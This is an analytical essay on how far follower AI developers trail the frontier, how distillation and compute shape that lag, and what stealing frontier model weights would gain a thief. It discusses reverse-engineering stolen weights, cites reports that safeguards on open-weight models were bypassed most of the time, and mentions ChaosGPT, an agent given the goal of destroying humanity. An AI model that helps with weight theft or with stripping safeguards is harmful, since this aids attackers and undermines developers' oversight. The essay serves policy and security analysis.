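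Two models can converge on one scale and stay far apart on another. Suppose one makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the other on 0.1%. Their single-step scores, 99% and 99.9%, are nearly tied. But if any mistake causes a task to fail, the first model has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while the second has the same chance on a task of about 693.

The ECI has no maximum, and scores on it rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. A follower with a constant fraction of the leader's compute should therefore stay a constant number of points behind. Epoch AI measured something close to this.

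### How many months a compute deficit costs

The same reasoning gives the follower's lag in months. Suppose the leader's training compute grows by a factor of c each year, and better algorithms multiply the value of each unit by a each year. Its effective compute then grows by c × a. The follower has the same algorithms and the same growth, but only 1/r of the leader's compute. It reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown r-fold, so

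lag in years = ln r / (ln c + ln a)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute (r = 10), and both increase their compute fourfold (c = 4) and their efficiency threefold (a = 3) each year, then their effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The follower needs ln 10 / ln 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months, to grow tenfold and reach the leader's current level. The leader's effective compute also grows tenfold in that time, so the follower needs another 11 months to reach the new frontier. Because r never changes, this repeats indefinitely, and the standing lag equals the catch-up time.

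The fourfold growth figure is now slightly out of date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which shortens the lag to ten months.

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute deficit, it changes relatively little even when the deficit changes a lot. With the original growth rates, a follower with a twentieth of the leader's compute is only about three months further behind than one with a tenth. For the same reason, a follower that wants to halve an 11-month lag must cut its deficit from tenfold to about threefold.

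When everyone's algorithms improve faster, the follower's lag in time shrinks, but the gap in effective compute stays the same. If algorithms improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, the lag would drop from 11 months to under eight, but the leader would still have ten times the follower's effective compute.

Some developers have better algorithms than others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the training compute of 809 models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It estimates that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as small developers, and that Microsoft was 60 times as efficient as small developers. Even within one company, some models were about 40 times as efficient as others.

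If the leader's methods are twice as efficient as the follower's, a tenfold compute deficit is equivalent to a twentyfold one. But the leader may not be the more efficient developer. Microsoft ranked second in efficiency without leading at the frontier, and Mertens and colleagues found weak evidence that developers of smaller models are more efficient.

An algorithm that everybody shares can still help the leader most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains come from a few innovations that help more at larger scale. The main one was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, the switch had the same effect as using 6.3 times as much compute in tiny training runs and 26 times as much in runs 30 times larger. Such an innovation makes capability rise faster with compute, so a follower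 with a tenth of the leader's compute ends up further behind in capability, even when both adopt it. The evidence comes from very small models, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds at frontier scale.

### Reaching a known level is cheaper than reaching a new one

The threefold yearly gain in the worked example comes from an older study of how models learn from text, covering 2012 to 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a similar figure, 3.5-fold. But "efficiency" can mean two things here, which may improve at different rates.

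**Catch-up efficiency** measures how fast the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached falls over time. **Frontier efficiency** measures how much the best models improve when better methods are used with the same compute. Catching up is easier because the follower knows that the level is possible, may have heard how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs.

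In Mertens and colleagues' data, better methods contributed little at the frontier but greatly reduced the compute needed to reach lower scores. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best MMLU-Pro score rose from 30% to 85%, and the growth in compute is enough to explain the whole rise. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold. The study leaves out reasoning models and relies on outside estimates of compute for some closed models, though dropping those estimates didn't change the pattern.

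The lag formula should use the rate of catch-up efficiency, because that is what a follower needs to match a past model. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published an estimate far above threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each of a series of score levels, the author found the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. The slope of a line through those models shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell. Averaged over all levels, weighted by how much the author trusted each, it fell 57-fold per year, and the median was 16-fold.

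As a check, the author compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on most tests with an eleventh of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls roughly 46-fold a year.

In the online discussion of the analysis, one commenter suspected that the result depended mostly on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both had used enormous compute to make up for mediocre algorithms, so almost any later model would look efficient next to them. When the author excluded them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

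The commenter also made a second objection, which was harder to answer, that the method can't be reliable when its estimates for single levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The author agreed that the exact number deserved little confidence, but replied that even the lower results were mostly above threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had used nearly the same method and found anything from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. That result is in an appendix because it was trusted less than the paper's main estimate.

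The commenter also thought the estimate was too high because newer models train more heavily for benchmarks. Many of them also reason at length before answering, which moves part of the cost from training to use. The author accepted the point about benchmarks but considered reasoning a real improvement in method.

The commenter and the author ended up with similar estimates. The commenter expected one particular level to become about 13 times cheaper over the next year, and the author expected 20 times. Both thought three times was too low. The author's overall estimate was also 20 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

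Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is more cautious, with a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80% range from 2 to 50. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the formula then gives these lags:

| Yearly fall in compute for a known level | Source of the rate | Lag if compute grows 4× a year | Lag if it grows 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Older estimate | 11.1 months | 10.2 months |
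| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 7.5 months | 7.1 months |
| 20× | MIRI author's overall view | 6.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 60× | MIRI's weighted average | 5.0 months | 4.8 months |

The lower rows fit the measured lags much better than the first. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. The size of the gap fits too. The ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so a six-month lag should mean a gap of about 7 points, and an 11-month lag about 13. Epoch AI measured a gap of 8 points in early 2026.

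This is weaker evidence for fast catch-up than it looks, because a smaller compute deficit would produce the same lag if efficiency rose more slowly. If efficiency rose only threefold a year, a follower with a bit more than a quarter of the leader's compute would also be six months behind.

Even at the 200-fold end of the MIRI author's range, the lag is four months. The formula gives a lag of zero only when r is 1, meaning that the follower has as much compute as the leader or enough of an efficiency advantage to make up the difference.

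### Can followers make up for a tenfold deficit?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines whether such an advantage exists. The tenfold deficit is realistic, and for some followers it understates the gap. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The essay considers three ways to make up the difference: inventing better methods than the leaders, copying theirs, and training on the outputs of their models. Each narrows the gap only to the extent that it benefits followers more than leaders, since equal gains would leave the tenfold deficit unchanged.

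Epoch AI concludes that invention probably favors the leaders. Testing ideas takes compute, and leaders can run more tests. They also pay junior researchers more, with those at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The Transformer, the laws relating compute to performance, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Followers also invent, partly because their resources are limited. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to cut the memory that long texts require. A developer with small training runs can also try riskier ideas, because a failed run wastes less compute.

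Copying a model can be quick. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won a scientific competition in 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team built a program that scored 80% to AlphaFold 2's 90%, using about half the training compute and only a rough description of the original. Several other developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first.

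Still, copying takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leader would keep working during those months. The leader also gets ideas from followers, especially those that publish their methods and weights.

If followers could copy what works, they should be able to skip most experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on the final training runs that produce their models. Denain and Wu (2026) tested this in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, using documents that MiniMax and Z.ai filed before listing their shares. Final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure fits the prediction, but it drops to about 12% without the company's video models. Three companies can't settle the question,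 but the two followers were clearly still paying for many experiments of their own.

### Learning from the leader's outputs

Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of the three. A follower can distill a stronger model through ordinary access, by sending it many requests and training on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude, in violation of its terms. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

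*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, estimates that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One stage of training the open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of example answers. So the data could have made a real difference to MiniMax and Moonshot, but DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much.

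It is hard to estimate how much compute distillation saves. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, which reached some scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, with several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models needed. In some comparisons on a mathematics test, they needed less by a factor of hundreds or more, which suggests that the savings depend heavily on the subject. Broader comparisons show smaller gains. Olmo 3 beat similar open models with a sixth of the training data, though distillation was only one of the reasons. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence that distillation reduces compute several-fold across a broad range of skills, and doubts that the savings reach tenfold.

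In the lag formula, a threefold saving reduces a tenfold deficit to 3.3-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year and other efficiency threefold, the lag falls from 11 months to about six. A fivefold saving would reduce it to a little over three months. (Applying the saving to the catch-up rates of 16-fold and more would be wrong, because those rates already include gains from distillation.) Several-fold savings are therefore enough to explain why followers are months behind rather than a year, but they don't eliminate the lag.

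Distillation through ordinary access has other limits:

- **The student can be too small.** R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.
- **Extra compute erodes the benefit.** Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the size of the student. It also pays only if the teacher already exists or will teach many students.
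- **The leader controls access.** It can keep its best model to itself or to selected customers for months. It can also hide the model's reasoning, and public interfaces don't reveal the full set of probabilities behind each word, which a thief with the weights would have.
- **Some training can't be borrowed.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. Interconnects points out that generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and that another model's attempts are no substitute.

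The last limit also means that followers depend less on distillation than their critics suppose. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled examples mostly give a model a starting point, and that the later reinforcement learning produces the big gains. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that it could skip the examples and still get a reasoning model, though a less polished one. American developers pay human experts for similar examples, and Chinese developers could do the same, though it would cost more than distillation. Beren works at Zyphra, which itself distills from other developers' models, but DeepSeek's public result supports the argument. If the argument is right, cutting off access to models for distillation would slow followers somewhat without stopping them.

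Distillation also doesn't strictly limit a student model to its teacher's level. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than its larger Opus, probably in part because it had learned from Opus. A student can pass an old teacher if its developer adds enough training of its own, but it takes the lead only if it does this before the leader releases its next model.

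Kimi K3 provided an early test of Epoch AI's argument three months after the essay came out. scaling01 reports that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot had done an impressive job of catching up, but Kimi K3 was still more than four months behind on the ECI.

### How a follower could overtake

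Epoch AI doesn't rule out that a follower will take the lead, and a breakthrough is the most direct way to do it. If a follower discovered a method worth ten times its compute, and no one else had it, the follower would catch up at once. Gains that large do occur. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a rough guess. A new method can also put leader and follower on more equal terms, because experience with the old one counts for less.

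Such a lead is hard to keep. Once the leader learns the follower's method, it can apply it with ten times the compute, and the old gap returns. This may happen quickly. Epoch AI repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. A follower would have to keep its discovery secret, but most leading Chinese developers publish their weights and describe their methods.

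Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that openness helps Chinese developers stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips. Outsiders had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. If developers learn from each other's published experiments, each can achieve more than its own compute budget suggests. But American developers can read the same papers, so openness narrows the deficit only to the extent that Chinese developers make better use of them.

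The other route is to get more chips, which reduces r itself. TIME notes that China has ample electricity for data centers but that its developers are limited by chips, so looser American export controls or more domestic production could make a large difference. Smuggling already helps a little. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia.

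Leaders may also find it harder to keep growing. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the world's supply of AI compute by taking a larger share of it. Once they hold most of the supply, they can grow only about as fast as chip production does. If a follower's compute then doubled relative to the leader's every year, the follower would close a tenfold gap in a little over three years.

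For now, the gap in chip supply is widening. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Huawei, China's main hope for domestic chips, was on course to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI expects that figure to fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory.

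## What does a single theft of weights gain, and for how long?

A follower that steals a finished model gets the result of the leader's training run without needing the chips for it. But the follower still has the same compute deficit when it starts work on its own next model.

Nobody has been able to measure how much a thief gains from stealing model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though it warned that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. However, the measured lags are enough for a rough calculation of the gain.

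### Months of early access

Suppose the leader releases a model today, and the follower would match it unaided in L months. If the follower steals the weights when the model is d months old, it has that level of capability earlier than it otherwise would by

early access = L − d

Suppose that both sides progress at the same steady speed, so that the follower's standing lag before the theft is also L, and that the stolen model doesn't speed up the follower's own research. On the day of the theft, the follower's best model is the stolen one, which is d months old, so the lag drops from L to d. The lag then grows by a month every month as the stolen model ages and the leader keeps progressing. When the lag is back at L, the follower's own models have reached the stolen model's level, and the follower is where it would have been without the theft.

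With L = 6 and d = 1, the lag falls from six months to one, a gain of five months. A month later, the lag is two months and the gain is four. Five months after the theft, the gain is gone. Over those five months, the follower is on average 2.5 months closer to the frontier than it would have been without the theft.

Six months is a reasonable middle value for L, but the evidence allows a wide range. Epoch AI's average for early 2026 was four months, and *how far behind are open models* found lags of up to ten months on private benchmarks. Stealing a month-old model would therefore gain between three and nine months. If L is very short, there is little point in stealing weights, since with L = 2 a month-old model gains only one month. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post on attackers' motives, Banerjee guesses that some states might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights,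 but doubts that they are worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

L also depends on who the thief is. If the thief is a developer, L runs until it finishes its own equivalent model, which may be some weeks before that model's release. For a criminal group that trains no models, L runs until somebody else publishes the weights of an equivalent model.

### One theft or many

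A thief that can take each new model as it appears is in a very different position. Suppose it steals a month-old model every three months. Its standing lag, in months, then compares with the other cases as follows:

| Months since the first theft | No theft | One theft | A theft every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4, then 1 |
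| 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 4, then 1 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 4, then 1 |

As long as access continues, the lag varies between one and four months and averages 2.5 months instead of six. Once the thefts stop, the last stolen model falls further behind the frontier, and the lag returns to six months within five months of the last theft.

If the thefts were five months or more apart, the lag would return to six months before each one, so the thief would make a series of separate gains without lastingly reducing the lag. Leaders release models often enough for a thief to steal a new one every three months. Cloutier and colleagues found an average of one frontier release every 51 days. At that pace, a month-old stolen model has about three weeks left as the best model in public use.

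The gain from a single theft is limited by the stolen model's catch-up time, because the follower would have had an equally good model after L months anyway. The leader's later progress doesn't change that date. If the leader released a much better model the day after the theft, the thief would still have the stolen model five months early, but that model would be much further behind the frontier. To keep the standing lag down, the thief has to steal later models too.

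Even continuing access can't put the thief ahead of the leader, at least while the stolen models don't help it build better ones. The thief can take only models the leader already has, so at best it can match the leader, by stealing each model on the day the leader finishes it.

### Theft before release

So far d has been the time since a model's release. If the leader finishes a model two months before releasing it and the thief takes it at once, d is −2. The follower would have matched the model six months after release, so the gain is 6 − (−2) = 8 months.

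An eight-month gain starts larger than a five-month gain and lasts longer. The follower is an average of four months closer to the frontier for eight months, compared with an average of 2.5 months closer for five months. Multiplying the average reduction in the gap by its duration gives 32 for the earlier theft and 12.5 for the later one. By that rough measure, taking the model three months sooner makes the theft about two and a half times as valuable.

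The delay also limits a thief that can reach only released models. If the leader holds each model back for two months, a thief that takes each one on release day is always two months behind what the leader's own staff are using. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) similarly argues that a fast follower would have to steal internal models to reach the leading edge. A thief that took GPT-5 when OpenAI launched it in August 2025 would have missed another model that OpenAI already had. That model had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, and OpenAI didn't plan to release it for months.

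AI Frontiers expects companies to keep their best models internal for longer as those models become more useful for research. This is plausible, but the limited evidence so far points the other way. Cloutier and colleagues report two cases, and the delay before release was shorter in the later one.

What a thief gains also depends on whether the model has been released. Before release, theft is the only way for an outsider to use the model. After release, a follower can usually pay to use it, openly or through intermediaries. Stealing the weights then adds control, because the thief can remove the safeguards and run the model without the developer seeing the thief's requests.

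### The case of Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company made an early version available to its staff on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. The public got access to Fable 5, a model of similar overall capability, on 9 June.

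Raschka's measurements suggest that followers had matched or nearly matched Mythos Preview by 3 December. If they drew level on that day, a theft would have gained:

| Date of theft | What happened on that date | Early access |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff began using an early version | 9.3 months |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced the model | 7.9 months |
| 7 May | The model had been out for a month | 6.9 months |
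| 9 June | Anthropic launched Fable 5 | 5.8 months |

The figures are smaller if a follower caught up before December, and larger if the newest open-weight models still fall slightly short. The trends scaling01 fitted in July implied longer gains, of 10 to 12.4 months for a theft on 24 February.

The February figure also assumes that the early version was as good as the one Anthropic announced. Anthropic saves "snapshots" of a model at various points in training, so a thief might take an unfinished one. If the February version was weaker, followers would have matched it sooner. On the other hand, Anthropic also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards, and a thief who took that one would not need to remove any.

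For some uses, the June launch would not have ended the thief's advantage. Anthropic released its new model that month in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, went only to a small number of trusted partners. A follower that wanted help with cyberattacks therefore could not get it by subscribing.

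Mythos Preview also shows that the average lag is a poor guide to the value of stealing a particular model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend. If the frontier had needed seven more months to reach that level at its usual pace, a follower six months behind the frontier would have needed 13 months to match the model.

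Thirteen months is probably too long, because Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one test in August, though Epoch AI placed it lower. A thief with one opportunity would gain most by stealing a model that is a large jump over its predecessors, because followers would probably take longest to match it.

### Running the stolen model

The formula assumes that the thief can use the model on the day it gets the weights. If the thief needs s months to get the model working, early access falls to L − d − s months. With L = 6 and d = 1, one month of preparation leaves a gain of four months, and five months leaves no gain.

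The thief may spend some of that time working out how the model is built. A file of weights is a set of large tables of numbers, which software must combine in the right order with the right operations. *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, an online discussion of this problem, suggests that the file itself reveals a good deal about the structure. It usually contains the name and size of each table, from which an engineer can often guess the layers. If the model uses a standard mathematical function between layers, the thief can try the common ones and see which gives the best results.

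Unusual designs are harder, and one participant guessed that the work could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, mostly spent reinventing the developer's methods. Outsiders needed a fair amount of effort to get even Google's open model Gemma working properly, although they had a paper describing it and a faulty program to start from. These estimates are informal, and several participants thought the worst case unrealistic because a thief who can reach the weights can probably reach some of the code too. Banerjee makes the same assumption. With the code, the delay is probably weeks. A thief with continuing access should also need less time for each later model if the developer keeps using a similar design.

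Hardware is a more lasting constraint. According to scaling01, Mythos is rumored to have 10 trillion weights, which fill 10 terabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy would need at least 125 chips, not counting the memory the model uses while running. A government or a large company could easily get that many, but an individual couldn't. Someone with one consumer graphics card would do better to wait, since Epoch AI found that models small enough for such cards match frontier performance within a year.

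A thief gains more from stolen weights the more copies of the model it can run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a leading developer can run "millions" of copies of a new model on the chips that trained it. A thief with a tenth of the chips could run about a tenth as many copies, so it could do only about a tenth as much work as the leader with an equally capable model.

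Ord argues that running costs could take away most of the value of stolen weights. Models can often give better answers when they use more computation per question. Suppose training compute stopped growing at GPT-4's level, and all further progress came from using a hundred times more computation per question. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which was falling about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay for the extra computation. If it used the model as heavily as people use today's leading models, its running costs would far exceed the training cost it had saved.

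The first half of that scenario hasn't come true. Training compute is still growing fast, so stolen weights contain the results of ever larger training runs. But the thief does have to pay the running costs, and chips that run a stolen model aren't available for training.

That last point casts doubt on the assumption that the follower's own progress continues as before. In the extreme case, the follower stops its own development on the day of the theft and resumes five months later. The stolen model is then six months old, but the follower's own best model is only as good as the frontier was 11 months earlier. If the follower resumes at its old pace and can't build on the stolen weights, it needs another five months to match the stolen model, and its standing lag settles at 11 months instead of six. A follower that uses stolen weights in place of its own training runs saves money but falls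 further behind.

### How the victim might respond

Banerjee expects that if a thief offered a stolen model to the public, the victim would release its best model and undercut the thief on price, because the victim has more chips and lower costs per customer. That release would end the period in which the thief has the best model on the market, but the victim would have less time to test the model first. It would not change the thief's L − d months of early access.

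If the stolen model was unreleased, the victim could release it immediately. The thief would lose exclusive use of it, and other followers could start studying the model two months sooner. If they need six months from release to match it, the thief's advantage over them would last six months instead of eight.

The victim could also tighten its security, which would limit an attacker with continuing access to a single theft. Banerjee thinks an attacker might get only "one chance", but would not be surprised if it got many, because security is hard. The victim's response depends largely on whether it discovers the theft. Selling or publishing the model makes discovery more likely, because a developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious copy. A thief therefore has a better chance of stealing the next model if it uses the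 first one quietly.

Some defenses would also come too late to stop the next few thefts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that measures such as securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. Unless quicker measures kept the thief out, a theft every three months would yield eight models in two years.

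## For which uses is an older model enough, and for which does the gap count?

How much five months of early access is worth depends on what the thief wants the model for. *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Nevo, who had just led a study of weight security at the American think tank RAND. Rodriguez asked him whether stolen weights lose their value because newer models soon surpass them, and Nevo replied that it depends on the use. If countries are competing to have the most capable models, it matters that the stolen one ages, though a theft might still bring "years of advantage". But Nevo worried most about people using a model "to do something terrible". If a model is good enough for that, it hardly matters that its developer has a better one a few months later.

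The figure of "years" now looks too long, because an equally good open-weight model can be expected within one year. But the distinction between uses doesn't depend on that figure.

### A fixed level, or parity with a rival

A stolen model that can do a job on the day of the theft can do the same job two years later, because its weights don't degrade. Some uses need only a fixed level of capability, because the job stays about as hard. Others need parity with a rival, so they get harder whenever the rival gets a better model.

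Suppose a thief takes a model that scores 160 on the ECI, while the frontier rises by 15 points a year. If a job requires 155 points, the model can do it now and will still be able to next year. The theft doesn't help with a job that requires 165 points, however new the model is. In a contest with the leader, the thief falls behind, because after a year the leader's model scores 175 and the stolen one still scores 160.

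Nevo gave an example of a job that was too hard for GPT-4. Within a month of the model's launch, somebody built an agent on it called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity, but the agent made little progress.

Pilz and colleagues note that a model usually becomes useful for a task gradually as its performance improves, so in practice the required level is a range. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and that the model completed three of them at least once. An attacker with many possible targets might be content with a model that usually fails, but would do better with one that fails less often. So a newer model adds some value even for fixed-level uses, though the older one stays as useful as it was.

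The fixed-level uses that cause most concern are weapons work and attacks on ordinary targets. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible possibility. Banerjee also lists mass surveillance among the things a state might do with a stolen model. A state that wants to sort its citizens' messages isn't competing with anyone else's model. Models that anyone can download are probably already good enough for much of that work, in which case stolen weights add little.

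For a use that needs only a fixed level of capability, a stolen model no longer gives the thief an advantage once an equally capable model is freely available without effective safeguards. A closed model with safeguards doesn't remove the advantage, because a paying customer has to get past the developer's filters and risks a ban.

The release of an equally capable open-weight model usually has this effect. AISI explains that monitoring, filters and bans require control over access to the model, which the developer gives up by publishing the weights. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still works after release, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and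 never got past those of the Claude models they tested. They wrote this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of earlier open-weight models.

### The time defenders have to prepare

Defenders can also use the months between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread, because they know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

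Toner was arguing against plans to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. Such plans might work for what Toner calls a "frontier target", such as limiting who can train the most advanced models, because this takes huge numbers of chips. They work badly for a "fixed-capability target", such as preventing novices from hacking a power grid, because a given capability gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch the mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

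If a capability is bound to spread, society can use the time before it does to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more work on adaptation to complement restrictions on the models themselves. Toner suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner adds that developers can delay the spread by keeping new models private for a while, and that researchers can give defenders an earlier start by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner.

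AISI makes a similar point about hacking, where it describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders.

The limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a buffer. Fasano and colleagues report that selected partners, who got the model in April 2026, used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months after the model was announced, attackers could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at building complete attacks.

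Whether the buffer had ended by then depends on the test. Irregular found GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model it had tested, but still behind the leaders. GLM-5.3 also ranked below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index. The buffer had very probably ended by November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as June's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than earlier ones.

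AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber abilities before release. If open-weight developers could do this effectively, their models would lag further behind the frontier in hacking, and stolen weights with the full ability would stay valuable for longer. AISI's result suggests that the reduction was too small to have much of this effect, although the model might have scored higher without it.

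A theft shortens the buffer, at least with respect to the thief. Suppose a capability would spread L months after it first appears, but somebody steals the model after d months. Defenders then have d months to prepare for that thief instead of L. They lose L − d months, which is also how much earlier the thief gets the capability. If the thief publishes the weights, defenders lose those months with respect to everyone. Banerjee thinks that activists might publish them out of conviction, but that governments probably wouldn't, because they would suffer diplomatically if the world learned of the theft. A secret theft is also dangerous, because defenders who don't know about it will go on planning as if they had L months.

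How much harm this does depends on how long the preparations take. With L = 6 and d = 1, defenders are exposed for the following periods:

| Time defenders need | Exposure without a theft | Exposure to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | 3 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| 24 months | 18 months | 23 months |

Finding and fixing flaws in one program may take only a few months, so a theft can create a period of exposure that would not otherwise have existed. Some of the biological defenses that Toner mentions, such as a universal flu vaccine, would take far longer, so the theft would add five months to a period of exposure that would have occurred anyway.

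### Would an early leak of Mythos Preview have been a disaster?

Some people doubt that losing the buffer would do great harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He expected more security incidents, but as "an acceleration" of an existing problem rather than a new kind of risk. The evidence was that GLM-5.3 had by then been available for over a month, and little had visibly changed.

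Later in October, researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software. On 30 October Lambert still largely stood by the claim, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He also stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, one attack that Epoch AI built against Firefox works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared.

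That last point would have applied in April too, and is a good reason to doubt the worst predictions. But the calm in September and October, after GLM-5.3's release, shows roughly what happens when a buffer ends, and is weak evidence about a leak in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent about five months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers the model at the start of that work, with no buffer.

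### Contests with a rival

Pilz and colleagues give trading and lawsuits as examples of zero-sum competition, where a model is valuable only insofar as it beats an opponent's. A trading program that is slightly faster than the others can take nearly all the profit from a small price difference, so being slightly behind can be almost as bad as being far behind.

In a contest like this, a stolen model loses its value quickly as it ages. If the developer has already released the model and the thief's competitors can subscribe to it, the theft saves the thief the subscription fee but gives it no advantage. A trading firm that stole an unreleased model would have an advantage until the developer released it or competitors got something equally good elsewhere. So the relevant comparison is with the models competitors actually use, which may be well behind the frontier.

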